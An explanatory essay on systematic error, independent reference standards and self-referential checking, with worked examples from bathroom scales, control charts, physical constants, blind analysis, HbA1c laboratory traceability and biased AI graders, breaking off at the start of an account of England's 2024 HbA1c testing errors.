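# Self-referential measurement and independent reference standards in medicine, manufacturing, auditing and AI assessment

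## Systematic error, reference standards and self-referential measurement

Self-referential measurement means judging a system against its own past outputs, copies that share its flaws, or its own account of itself. For example, suppose a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg heavy. An owner who weighs 70 kg sees 72 every day, and if they gain a kilogram, the scale shows 73. The readings are consistent and track changes correctly, so no number of them would reveal the error. To find it, the owner has to check the scale against something independent, such as an iron weight of known mass.

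The terms for describing this problem come from metrology, the science of measurement. The field's common dictionary is the *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The committee's eight international member bodies include the international federation for clinical chemistry and the two main standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Several of the dictionary's definitions differ from everyday usage in ways that matter for what follows.

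### Random and systematic error

Anyone who steps on a scale five times in a row will probably see five slightly different numbers. The part of the error that varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next is random error. The part that stays the same, or varies in a predictable way, is systematic error, or bias. (Strictly, JCGM keeps the word "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error. Most people use it for the error itself, and the difference rarely causes trouble.) A simple model puts the parts together:

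reading = true value + bias + random error

or, in symbols, R = T + b + e. For the scale above, T is 70 kg, b is 2 kg, and e is a small amount that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with an average of zero over many weighings.

Averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. If the random errors are unrelated to one another and have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ at 0.16 kg, averaging a hundred readings reduces this to 0.016 kg, or 16 grams. The bias is the same in every reading, so the owner's average of about 72 kg still contains all of it.

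Bias can vary with the quantity being measured. A scale that reads 2.5% heavy adds 2 kg for an 80 kg person and 1 kg for a 40 kg sack. This is still systematic error, because anyone who knew the rule could predict it. Bias can also change slowly as a spring ages, which is one kind of drift.

Two further terms describe how good a set of measurements is. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree with one another. Trueness is how closely the average of a great many measurements agrees with a reference value. Suppose the same 70 kg person tries two scales, with these invented results:

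| | Five readings (kg) | Average (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) | Average minus true weight (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale A | 71.8, 72.2, 72.0, 72.1, 71.9 | 72.0 | 0.16 | +2.0 |
| Scale B | 69.0, 71.2, 70.4, 69.6, 69.8 | 70.0 | 0.84 | 0.0 |

Scale A is more precise and scale B is truer, although B's average of exactly 70.0 is partly luck, given so much scatter and only five readings. A shopper who tried both scales without knowing their own weight would see only the readings, averages and standard deviations, and would sensibly buy scale A. The last column requires knowing the person's true weight from a source other than these two scales.

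Many people use "accuracy" as a synonym for "precision", which JCGM calls erroneous. Accuracy is how close a measured value is to the true value, so both bias and random error reduce it, and a precise instrument can still be inaccurate.

Precision is much easier to check than trueness because of how random and systematic error are defined. Each is the difference between a measured value and some other value. For random error, JCGM uses the average that an infinite number of repeated measurements of the same thing would give. The owner of a bathroom scale can approximate that average alone by stepping on and off the scale. For systematic error, the other value is a true value, the value of a measurement standard with negligible uncertainty, or a value fixed by agreement, and repeated weighing can't produce any of these.

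According to JCGM, the traditional view of error holds that the true value is unique and in practice unknowable. People can still estimate bias by measuring something whose value they know well enough from another source and comparing the result with that value. Any uncertainty in the outside value carries over to the estimate, but this is a much smaller limitation than having no outside value at all.

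### Calibration and independent references

Calibration is the procedure for making that estimate. JCGM describes it as first establishing how an instrument's displayed values relate to the values of measurement standards, then using that relation to convert later displayed values into results. The owner of the bathroom scale might put on a 20 kg weight and see 22 kg, then put on a 40 kg weight and see 42 kg. The error is 2 kg at both loads, so the owner would subtract 2 kg from later readings. Two weights are needed to tell a constant error from a proportional one. If the second display had been 44 kg, the error would have been proportional to the load, and the owner would divide later readings by 1.1.

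In everyday speech, "calibrating" an instrument often means turning a screw until it displays the right number. Metrologists call this adjustment and treat it as separate from calibration. JCGM notes that people often mistakenly call the adjustment of a measuring system "self-calibration". An internal routine that resets an instrument may make it work better, but it does not compare the instrument with a standard.

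The iron weight in this example is a reference standard. The term is used here in a sense broad enough to cover auditing, to mean an object, procedure or record with a value established independently of the system under test. JCGM calls the general idea a "measurement standard" and uses "reference standard" more narrowly, for the standard against which an organisation calibrates its other standards. Its examples of measurement standards range from a 1 kg mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms to a set of solutions of the hormone cortisol in human serum, each with a certified value. A standard comes with a stated value and a stated uncertainty, whereas an iron dumbbell with "20 kg" cast into its side usually has no stated uncertainty.

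Independence requires two things, and it is easy to get one without the other.

First, someone must have obtained the reference value without using the system being tested. Suppose the owner of the faulty scale puts a 20 kg toolbox on it, sees 22 kg, writes "22 kg" on the lid, and uses the toolbox to test the scale each January. The scale will pass every year as long as its error stays the same. A reading of 23 kg would reveal that the scale had changed, but the test can't detect the original 2 kg error because the label came from the scale itself.

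The second requirement is that the reference's errors have different causes from the system's errors. If the owner weighs the toolbox on a neighbour's scale, the value no longer comes from the scale under test. But if both scales came from the same factory with the same badly made spring, the neighbour's scale will also show 22. An iron weight meets both requirements if a calibration laboratory has compared it with a better weight, which was itself compared with a better one still (metrologists call this chain traceability). The iron weight's value does not depend on the bathroom scale, and a faulty spring cannot change it.

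JCGM illustrates the second requirement in its entry on primary reference procedures, which yield a result without any standard for the same kind of quantity. To find out how much water a 50 ml pipette delivers, a technician weighs the water in a beaker instead of pouring it into another measuring vessel. The technician then subtracts the weight of the empty beaker and converts mass to volume using the density of water at its actual temperature. A misplaced line on the pipette and a fault in the balance have no common cause, so they are unlikely to produce the same error.

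A reference is therefore independent only with respect to particular errors. Two scales of different makes have independent spring errors, but if both stand on the same thick carpet and it disturbs both readings, they share the error it causes. Anyone who calls a reference independent should be able to name the errors it does not share.

Reference values also come from several kinds of source, which meet the two requirements to different degrees. In a document for testing laboratories, the standards body ASTM (2008) lists three origins for an accepted reference value: scientific theory, experimental work by a national or international organisation, and a consensus drawn from collaborative work. Consensus needs the closest scrutiny. The average of twenty laboratories' results is probably better than any one result if their errors have different causes. But if all twenty use the same flawed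 method, the consensus contains the flaw, and a laboratory with a better method will appear to be wrong.

### Three forms of self-reference

Most people who check a system against itself do not realize they are doing so, because the comparison usually involves a second number, which looks like evidence. Such checks take three common forms.

The most familiar form of self-referential measurement compares a system's readings with its own earlier ones. Subtracting yesterday's reading from today's cancels any constant bias and leaves the change, which is often what people want to know. A person on a diet, for example, can track weight loss with a scale that always reads too high by the same amount. However, a change in the readings might come from the person or from the scale, and the readings alone are not enough to tell which.

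Comparison with copies is harder to recognise as self-referential, because the copies are separate objects. If ten scales from one production run agree, whether their agreement means anything depends on what differs between them. JCGM distinguishes precision under nearly identical conditions (same procedure, operator, instrument and place, within a short time) from precision under conditions in which the places, operators and instruments differ. Varying the conditions is useful because an error that is constant for one instrument can show up as scatter across many. Ten scales of different designs, each with its own bias, will disagree, which signals a problem, but a design fault shared by all ten will not make them disagree.

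JCGM's entry on whether two results are compatible notes that correlation also affects how far apart they should be. When the errors of two measurements tend to move together, the uncertainty of their difference is smaller than if the measurements were unrelated. Two closely related instruments should therefore agree closely whether or not they are right, and an observer who treats them as unrelated will give their agreement too much weight.

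The remaining form is the system's own account of itself. Some instruments run a self-test and light a green lamp if they pass. The test may well detect a flat battery or a broken wire. But if a scale's self-test uses the same sensor and stored constants as its weighing, it cannot detect an error in those constants, and the lamp will be green even when the scale is 2 kg out. People and organisations may also have an interest in what their accounts say. A shop manager's summary of the month's sales can be wrong because the till was wrong or because the manager wanted a bonus.

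Each of these comparisons can expose some faults, and people rely on them because they take little effort. But it is a mistake to treat a good result as evidence of trueness. Agreement with a system's own history is evidence of stability, and agreement with its copies is evidence of consistency. A favourable account from the system itself is evidence only that it lacks the faults it is equipped to report.

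### The question in three professions and in AI

Medical laboratories, manufacturers and auditors have long had to answer questions that consistency cannot settle: whether a blood result is right, whether a part is the right size, and whether a sale happened. In each case, a reading (the number on the patient's report, the figure on the gauge, the entry in the company's books) may or may not match the facts. Auditing differs from the other two because the error may be deliberate. A person can invent a sale and supply the paperwork for it, so the auditor has to consider where evidence came from as well as what it contains.

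The auditor's question also has a yes-or-no answer, which fits the measurement model less well than a weight does. JCGM's 2012 vocabulary excludes such cases because it does not apply the term "measurement" to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote between April and July 2026, adds a chapter on them. It uses "examination" where there is no magnitude to measure, and has entries for reference values, calibration, traceability and uncertainty in examinations. So metrologists now regard standards and calibration as useful for classifying things as well as measuring them.

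This matters for AI because much of the assessment of AI systems consists of classification, such as judging whether an answer is correct or a task is complete. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a November 2025 workshop on AI at which experts from national metrology institutes gave four presentations. The conclusions were, among others, that metrology and AI need a shared terminology, that metrological principles have value for assuring the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty is relevant when AI systems classify things. These conclusions express a committee's interest and are not evidence that any particular check works on an AI system.

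Assessing a deployed AI system also means checking whether its output is right. The ground truth is the correct answer for a case, established without using the system under test, and it serves the same purpose as the iron weight does for the scale. An operator who lacks ground truth can still use all three forms of self-reference, by comparing this month's outputs with last month's, having a closely related model score them, or reading the system's own report that it finished the job.

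The measurement model also applies to AI assessment if it is used on rates instead of single verdicts. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 customers' questions in a month, and a second AI model, acting as grader, accepts 920 of the answers. Specialists check the same answers against the company's records and find that 850 are correct. The reading is 92% and the reference value is 85%, so the grader's estimated bias is 7 percentage points. If the grader accepts 918 answers the next month and 922 the month after, an operator can see from the grader's figures alone that they are steady, but needs the specialists' review to learn that they are about 7 points too high.

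## Why comparison with past outputs cannot show a constant error

Some short algebra shows why the AI grader's steady monthly figures could not reveal its bias. The same algebra applies to a bathroom scale.

### Why the bias cancels

Take two readings from the same instrument and write each as true value plus bias plus random error:

R₁ = T₁ + b + e₁

R₂ = T₂ + b + e₂

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

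R₂ − R₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

The bias b cancels, so the difference is the same whether the scale is perfect, 2 kg out or 20 kg out. Comparing today's reading with the average of all past readings doesn't reveal b either, because that average also contains b.

It might seem that the owner could do better by studying the readings themselves instead of their differences. But for any number c,

(T + c) + (b − c) = T + b

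Suppose the readings average 72 kg. They could come from a 70 kg person on a scale that reads 2 kg heavy, a 72 kg person on a perfect scale, or a 75 kg person on a scale that reads 3 kg light. All three cases produce the same readings, including the scatter. Any method of estimating the constant error b from the readings alone must therefore give the same answer in all three cases, and that answer is wrong in at least two. Statisticians say b is not identifiable from such data.

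Taking more readings doesn't reveal a constant error, because averaging reduces only the random error. If a scale reads 2 kg too high, its 70 kg owner could take a hundred readings and report 72 kg with a 95% margin of about 0.03 kg. More readings would narrow the margin further, but the average would still be about 2 kg too high.

If the bias is proportional, the ratio of two readings is correct but the difference is slightly off. A scale that reads 2.5% heavy shows a 4 kg loss as 4.1 kg. The readings still cannot show whether the scale is biased, since an 80 kg person on this scale sees the same 82 kg as an 82 kg person on an accurate one.

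Separating T from b requires information from a source other than the instrument's own readings. With a 20 kg reference weight on the scale, T is known and b is the only unknown apart from the scatter. Sometimes theory supplies the known value. A surveyor who measures the three angles of a triangle on flat ground and gets a total of 181.5° knows that something is wrong, because geometry fixes the total at 180° independently of the instrument.

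The same cancellation makes self-comparison useful for tracking change. Of the two scales in the previous section, A is precise but biased, and B is truer but more scattered. The difference between two single readings has a standard deviation √2 times that of one reading, or 0.23 kg for A and 1.19 kg for B. A dieter who has lost 1 kg will almost certainly see a loss on scale A, but has about a one-in-five chance of seeing a gain on scale B. Scale A is therefore better for tracking change, as long as its bias stays constant. Self-comparison is also free and immediate, whereas someone has to buy and maintain a reference weight.

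### Control charts

The control chart is a more organised form of self-comparison used in factories and laboratories. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it for manufacturing in the 1920s, and Stanley Levey and E. R. Jennings introduced it to medical laboratories in 1950.

Suppose a laboratory monitors its glucose analyser with a large batch of control serum. A technician measures a portion of the serum every day for 20 days and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the results, say 5.5 and 0.1 millimoles per litre. The technician then draws a chart with a centre line at 5.5 and limits three standard deviations either side, at 5.2 and 5.8. Each day after that, the technician measures another portion and plots the result. If it falls outside the limits, someone looks for the cause before the laboratory reports patients' results. With normally distributed random errors,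 a stable analyser gives a false alarm only about once in 370 measurements.

This is a Levey–Jennings chart. On Shewhart's factory chart, an inspector typically measures a small sample of parts, say five every hour, and plots the average. Averages of five vary less than single measurements, so the limits are three standard deviations of the averages from the centre, or 3σ/√5, where σ is the standard deviation of single measurements.

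Such charts are good at detecting sudden jumps. If the analyser's readings shift by three standard deviations, half of the later results fall outside the limits, and the technician sees a signal in about two days on average. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 days on average to detect, so many laboratories add rules about patterns, such as eight results in a row on the same side of the centre line. These rules also help to catch trends. The charts can reveal extra scatter too, since about 13% of results fall outside the limits if the standard deviation doubles.

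Now suppose the serum's true value is 5.0. The analyser was already reading 0.5 too high during the first 20 days, so the centre line contains the error. The distance between a later result and the centre line is

(bias now − bias during the first 20 days) + random error

which averages zero for as long as the bias stays the same. The chart could look perfect for years. If an engineer then repaired the analyser so that it correctly read 5.0, the result would be five standard deviations below the centre line, and the chart would signal a fault.

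A process can therefore be stable and wrong. (A stable machine can also make parts that don't fit, so engineers assess process capability separately.) If the laboratory instead centred its chart on a value that someone else had established for the serum, the chart would show the bias, because it would no longer depend only on the laboratory's own history.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Whether a comparison reveals a slowly growing error depends heavily on which earlier data serve as the baseline. Suppose an instrument drifts upwards by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and a supervisor compares each week's reading of an unchanging control sample with the mean of the previous four weeks. In week t, the drift has added 0.1t, compared with an average of 0.1(t − 2.5) over the previous four weeks. The difference is always 0.25 standard deviations, which is too small to notice among the random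 errors.

The table compares this rolling baseline with a fixed one, the instrument's average reading before the drift began. All figures are in standard deviations and exclude random error. The last column assumes the instrument already read 2.0 too high on day one.

| Week | Error added by drift | Gap from previous four weeks | Gap from fixed baseline | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
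| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The drift alone passes the three-standard-deviation limit after week 30 with the fixed baseline, but never does with the rolling baseline. For a rolling window of k weeks, the gap between the current value and the baseline is 0.1 × (k + 1)/2 standard deviations, so even a full year's window gives only 2.65.

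A rolling baseline makes sense when normal values change over time, as a shop's sales do with the seasons. The questions that customers ask an AI system also change, so designers of drift monitors face the same choice of baseline. A supervisor who keeps every weekly figure can recover the drift later by adding up the changes. However, an error present from day one appears in neither gap column, and no calculation on the instrument's own records can recover it.

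### What happened with physical constants

Physicists who measure a constant of nature have no known value to check their result against, since that value is what they are trying to find. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, pointed out that experimenters often based their published margin of error on a series of their own observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series measures random error but, for the reasons above, contains no information about a constant bias.

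Youden, a consultant on experimental design at the US National Bureau of Standards, showed the consequences in "Enduring Values", an address he gave in 1968 and published in 1972. He collected 15 values of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, from 1895 to 1961. According to Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, each of the 14 later values fell outside the range given for the value before it.

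Youden's 24 values for the speed of light show a similar problem. They span 3.5 km/s, although half of the claimed errors were well under 0.5 km/s, as Cherry notes in *ERROR*, a statistics handout from the University of Waterloo.

Youden's third example suggests where such errors come from. Experimenters in Ottawa measured gravity by timing the fall of a graduated rule in an evacuated tube, with 32 drops of one rule in 1958 and 32 of another in 1959. The averages were 980.6139 and 980.6124 cm/s². The difference is nearly eight times what random error in the two averages would typically produce, even though the experimenters had calibrated both rules with equal care. Neither set alone gave any sign of a problem. Comparing them shows that at least one average was wrong, but not which one. The two sets were also 16 months apart, so something other than the rule may have changed.

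Youden complained that experimenters change almost nothing within their own laboratory, while everything differs in the next one, so nobody can trace a disagreement to its source. Cherry explains that the Ottawa team could have used two rules, two clocks and two air pressures in four balanced combinations of 16 drops each. The same 64 drops would then have allowed a fair comparison of the rules, the clocks and the pressures, provided that their effects simply add together. This would have greatly improved the experiment without extra drops, but it would not have revealed a fault common to both clocks.

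Later work suggests that Youden's examples were not unusual. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. It compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge uncertain quantities. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) describes the basic method, which treats a much more accurate modern value as the truth and divides the old value's error by its stated standard deviation. If the old uncertainties were right, only about 5% of these ratios would exceed 2.

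Applying this to successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime, Shlyakhter found that the errors themselves shrank over the years but the errors relative to the stated uncertainties did not. Physicists got closer to the modern value, and their confidence grew just as fast. (The modern value was an average of four measurements from 1990, and so had some error of its own.)

A much larger study avoids the need for a modern value. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, dividing the difference by the pair's combined uncertainty:

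z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two values and u₁ and u₂ their stated standard uncertainties. If those uncertainties were right and the errors followed the normal curve, a z above 5 would almost never occur. The weighted shares of large disagreements were:

| Field | z above 3 | z above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% |
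| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Expected from the normal curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Bailey attributes most large disagreements to unexpected systematic effects. For the first five years of LEP, a particle collider, nobody suspected that local trains were affecting measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle. Better monitoring then revealed odd variations in the collider's magnetic field, which investigators traced to current leaking from an electric railway. Researchers look for such effects by repeating measurements at different times and with different equipment, but they can never change everything at once.

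In the comparisons in the top row of the table, the laboratories did not know the expected value or one another's results, and they disagreed the most. One would expect this if knowing the earlier answer pulls results together, but the evidence is weak because the laboratories were also measuring different kinds of things.

### How old values influence new ones

A new experiment with new equipment can lose its independence from earlier ones if the experimenter uses their results to decide when to stop looking for mistakes. Suppose the accepted value of a constant is too low, and a physicist's first result is well above it. The physicist looks for errors and corrects a few that had pushed the result up. Once the result is close to the accepted value, the physicist stops looking, so any errors that pushed the result down remain. The new measurement then carries some of the old one's bias and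 appears to confirm the accepted value.

The speed of light may be an example. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, point to four measurements from 1930 to 1940 that agreed with one another but were 17 km/s below the later value. A newspaper reported the correction in October 1950 under the heading *Speed of Light*, saying that the accepted figure of 186,271 miles a second was wrong by 11 miles a second. Recent American and Swedish experiments agreed with the new British figure to within a kilometre a second. *Escape from Zanzibar*, a paper on precision in measurement, gives "bandwagon effect" and "intellectual phase locking" as names for the tendency of experiments from one period to agree.

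Klein and Roodman also looked for the effect in four quantities from modern particle physics, including the neutron's lifetime. They used chi-squared, which divides each measurement's distance from a chosen value by its uncertainty, then squares the results and adds them up. If the measurements scatter around that value as their uncertainties imply, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, here about 83. It was 131.2 around the averages that existed when each experimenter published and 249.7 around the final averages, so the measurements were closer to the values physicists accepted at the time than to the later ones.

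Klein and Roodman describe the effect as "not striking" and admit that they selected the quantities themselves. They also note that experiments that use the same technique can share its errors even if earlier values influenced no one. The evidence suggests that experimenters' expectations caused the effect, but it does not rule out other causes.

### Blind analysis

Blind analysis prevents this kind of influence by hiding the answer from the people working it out. In a common version, a computer program adds the same secret random number to every result. The physicists develop their corrections and look for mistakes using these shifted results. Once they have settled the method, they remove the secret number and accept the answer that comes out.

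This works because the secret number acts like the constant error in a faulty scale, except that it is added on purpose. It is the same every time, so it cancels out when the physicists compare two versions of the analysis. They can see that a correction raised the result by 3 units, but not whether it moved the result towards the accepted value.

Frank Dunnington did something similar by hand when he measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, in work published in 1932. As Klein and Roodman relate, his calculation needed the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make this angle close to, but not exactly, 340°, and did not learn the true value until he had finished the rest of the work.

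Other versions of blind analysis hide the data that would contain a discovery. Physicists looking for a rare event apply a series of selection rules to their data, and small biases in these rules add up. In Klein and Roodman's example, an experiment starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten rules in turn. Each should keep 90% of the remaining events, leaving about 872 at the end. If the physicists adjust the rules while watching the result, and each rule keeps just 1% more than it should, about 963 remain. That count is three standard deviations above what they expect, even though all the events are background.

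Some physicists object that people who can't see all their data may miss something unexpected. Klein and Roodman suggest leaving part of the data open for exploration. They also doubt that blinding can work where a person has to inspect events one by one. Blinding removes only the influence of the experimenter's expectations. It leaves any error in the apparatus unchanged, so physicists still have to measure that error and correct for it, or allow for it in the stated uncertainty.

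## Calibrated references in medical laboratories

A medical laboratory can check an analyser much as someone would check a bathroom scale, by measuring something with a known value. But blood spoils and varies from person to person, and someone has to establish what a sample contains before anyone can use it as a reference. The blood test HbA1c, which doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, shows how laboratories deal with these problems.

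Glucose in the blood slowly attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, forming HbA1c. Red blood cells live for about three months, so the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Laboratories report this share in millimoles per mole (mmol/mol), which is the number of HbA1c molecules in every thousand haemoglobin molecules. In England, a result of 48 or more indicates diabetes, and 42 to 47 indicates non-diabetic hyperglycaemia, often called pre-diabetes. A measurement bias of one or two units can therefore change the diagnosis of someone near a threshold.

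### From a patient's result to the definition of HbA1c

Suppose a patient's report shows 46 mmol/mol. Several comparisons lie behind that number, each of which depends on the next one up.

The first comparison is between the patient's blood and a calibrator. A routine analyser produces an electrical signal, and its software needs a rule for converting the signal to mmol/mol. To establish the rule, a technician runs calibrators, which are samples that the manufacturer supplies with stated values. If the stated value of a calibrator is 2 units too high, patients' results near that level will also be about 2 units too high, and recalibrating with the same vials won't correct the error. Calibration matters even more when an analyser doesn't isolate HbA1c. Trinity Biotech's Premier Hb9210, for example, measures all the haemoglobin with sugar attached and then calculates HbA1c from it, as the veterinary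 pathologist Freeman (2026) explains in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*.

The manufacturer gets the calibrator's value by comparing it with a certified reference material, a uniform, stable batch with a certificate that gives its value, the uncertainty and the method used to determine it. Manufacturers have to repeat the comparison for each new lot. *Analytical performances of a glycated albumin assay that is traceable to standard* describes such a system for a related diabetes test. The manufacturer measured the reference material against its own calibrators and got between 101% and 103% of the certified value.

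The certified value comes from a reference measurement procedure, which is too slow for routine use but has well-understood errors. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) established one for HbA1c in 2002. An enzyme cuts a short fragment from the end of the haemoglobin chain where the glucose attaches. The laboratory then separates the fragments with glucose from those without and measures their ratio. It calibrates this step with mixtures of pure HbA1c and pure unglycated haemoglobin in known proportions.

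A small network of laboratories runs the procedure and compares results every year. *Establishment and international comparison of reference methods for glycated hemoglobin* reports that 15 laboratories took part in 2024, and that IFCC uses the median of their results as the target for each sample. One member, in Beijing, estimated its expanded uncertainty as 0.96 mmol/mol for a sample at 31.2 and 2.33 for one at 81.6. (Expanded uncertainty here is twice the standard uncertainty, so the range of plus or minus 0.96 should contain the true value about 95% of the time.)

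The IFCC definition at the top of the chain covers only haemoglobin with glucose attached to the first amino acid of the beta chain. Older methods also counted some other substances, so the diagnostic limit of 48 mmol/mol (4.8% of the molecules) appears as 6.5% in the older units that American doctors still use. Both figures are valid, since a published equation converts one to the other. According to *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* (2022), international agreements in 2007 and 2010 made the IFCC system the only recognised reference for standardising the test.

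A result is traceable if a laboratory can document every comparison from the patient's report to the recognised standard, with an uncertainty at each step. If the steps' errors are unrelated, their standard uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²)

The table applies this to a patient near the diagnostic limit, with invented but plausible figures in mmol/mol.

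| Step | What someone compares | Uncertainty added | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified material | Material with the reference procedure | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Manufacturer's calibrator | Calibrator with the certified material | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Analyser's calibration | Analyser's signal with the calibrator | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Patient's result | Patient's blood with the calibrated scale | 1.0 | 1.22 |

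The final figure depends mostly on its largest contribution. A perfect certified material would reduce the figure only from 1.22 to 1.19, so a laboratory with a noisy analyser gains little from a better reference.

The total does not show an important difference between the steps, though. Averaging reduces the last 1.0, which varies from one measurement to the next, but not the 0.71 above it, which does not. If the manufacturer happens to measure a calibrator lot slightly high, that random error becomes a constant bias for every patient whose laboratory uses the lot.

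### A worked bias check

A laboratory can estimate its own bias by measuring a certified material as if it were a patient's sample. Suppose the certified value is 42.0 mmol/mol, with a standard uncertainty of 0.3. A technician measures the material ten times and gets an average of 44.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the estimated bias is 2.0 mmol/mol.

Chance might explain some of this, for two reasons. The average of ten readings has a standard error of 1.0/√10, or 0.32, and the certified value may itself be slightly wrong. The standard error of the estimated bias includes both:

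√(1.0²/10 + 0.3²) = √(0.10 + 0.09) ≈ 0.44

The bias of 2.0 is about 4.6 times this standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A rough 95% range for the bias is 1.1 to 2.9. A thousand readings would reduce the standard error only to 0.30, because the uncertainty of the certified value remains. Spreading the readings over several days and calibrations is usually more useful, since ten readings from one morning show only how the analyser performed that morning.

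Consider a patient whose true value is 46.5, below the diabetes limit of 48. With a bias of 2.0, the analyser's readings for this patient will average 48.5, above the limit. Single readings also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.0. An unbiased analyser would give this patient a reading of 48 or above about 7% of the time, while the biased one does so about 69% of the time.

A doctor might order a second test before making a diagnosis. This protects well against random error, but much less against bias if both samples go to the same analyser. An unbiased analyser would give this patient two results of 48 or above less than once in 200 attempts, while the biased analyser would do so almost half the time (0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48). The second test then seems to confirm the first because it has the same bias.

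In practice, laboratories check an analyser against several reference samples, because its bias can change with the level of HbA1c. *Evaluation of the analytical performances of the Cobas c513 analyser for HbA1c* tested a routine analyser on eight samples with IFCC-assigned values, measuring each three times. The average bias was +1.1 mmol/mol, but this is a poor guide to the bias in any one patient's result. The bias was −0.1 mmol/mol for the sample at 49.6, close to the diagnostic limit, and +3.0 for the sample at 88.6, where an extra 3 mmol/mol would not change a diagnosis.

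The evaluation accepted any bias below 5 mmol/mol. The 2.0 mmol/mol bias in the worked example would also pass, even though it is statistically clear and large enough to change a diagnosis. A bias check can estimate the size of an error, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable for patients.

### Commutability

The bias check assumes that the analyser responds to the reference material as it does to patients' blood. Metrologists call this property commutability. If a certified material lacks commutability, the bias estimate can be wrong even when the certified value is correct.

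Let b be the analyser's average error on patients' samples and m the additional error it makes on the reference material. Measuring the material gives

average reading − certified value = b + m

apart from random error. In the worked example, the technician found that b + m was about 2.0 and assumed that m was zero. But suppose the analyser measures patients' blood correctly, and a preservative in the material raises the reading by 2.0. The ten readings would look exactly the same. If the technician then subtracted 2.0 from every result, a patient with a true value of 49 would get 47, and the doctor might miss their diabetes. The opposite can also happen, with an m of −2.0 hiding a real bias of +2.0.

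Separating b from m requires patients' samples as well as the reference material. A laboratory measures both with two procedures, ideally the routine one and a reference procedure, then calculates the average difference between the procedures for the patients' samples and for the material. If the material is commutable, the two differences should be nearly equal. Commutability therefore depends on the pair of procedures as well as the material, so a material may be commutable with one analyser but not another.

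Such problems arise because two procedures may respond to different features of the same substance. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) gives the example of a protein test. The routine method uses an antibody that recognises part of the protein's folded shape, while the reference method cuts up the protein and counts one of the fragments. Processing that altered the shape but left the fragment intact would change only the routine result. The problem also occurs outside medicine. One laboratory's coal test disagreed with the standard method on a certified hard coal because the laboratory had calibrated its test with other types of hard coal.

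Linsinger and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested three reference materials for metals in blood. An atom of lead is the same in any sample, but the producers had altered the blood around it to make the materials stable. They had broken open the blood cells, removed debris, added calcium and metals, and freeze-dried the result. Most of the certified values also came from laboratories that dissolve blood in acid before measuring it, whereas hospital laboratories usually just dilute it.

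The study sent 42 blood samples from donors, 22 of them with added metals, to three laboratories, along with six samples of each reference material in a random order. One laboratory used the acid method and the other two used different dilution methods. For each metal, the researchers took the difference between the results of the acid method and a dilution method, and calculated how far this difference for the reference material was from the difference for the donors' blood.

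They also set a limit on acceptable departures. For each metal and concentration, they took the median of the largest errors that various testing schemes allow laboratories and multiplied it by 3/8. For lead in the middle material, a median of 20 micrograms per litre gave a limit of 7.5. A material passed if the departure and its margin of uncertainty were entirely within the limit and failed if they were entirely outside it; otherwise, the result was inconclusive.

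Of the 22 verdicts in the published table, five were "commutable", one was "not commutable" and 16 were inconclusive, mainly because the limits were small compared with the study's uncertainty. The researchers estimated that for most metals they would have needed about 20 samples of each reference material instead of six, and for lead in the middle material about 82,000.

The researchers then widened the limits, calculated how much this would add to the uncertainty of laboratories' results, and judged the increase acceptable. With the wider limits, they declared the materials commutable for every certified metal except chromium in the weakest material, which they could not evaluate because its chromium level was below that of the lowest donor sample. This procedure is reasonable, and earlier guidance recommends it when the first limit proves unrealistic. However, they applied the wider limits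 to the same measurements, and the same three scientists had also certified the materials. The study supports the claim that any extra error is small enough for these uses, but it does not show that the extra error is zero, and it found a statistically significant difference for mercury in the two stronger materials.

An older method of judging commutability checks whether the reference material falls within the range expected to contain 95% of patients' samples. Linsinger and colleagues point out that almost any material will pass if patients' results are scattered widely enough. A noisy study therefore gives a favourable result under this method, but an inconclusive one under the newer method.

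### The HbA1c errors in England in 2024 and 2025

Faults in the HbA1c chain affected many patients in England in 2024. In September, the trust that runs Luton and Dunstable Hospital said that about 11,000 people needed new tests, according to the BBC's *Thousands to be re-tested in diabetes results error*. The trust described an "intermittent issue" with one machine on certain dates in April and July. The machine was a Premier Hb9210, and other hospitals had the same problem.

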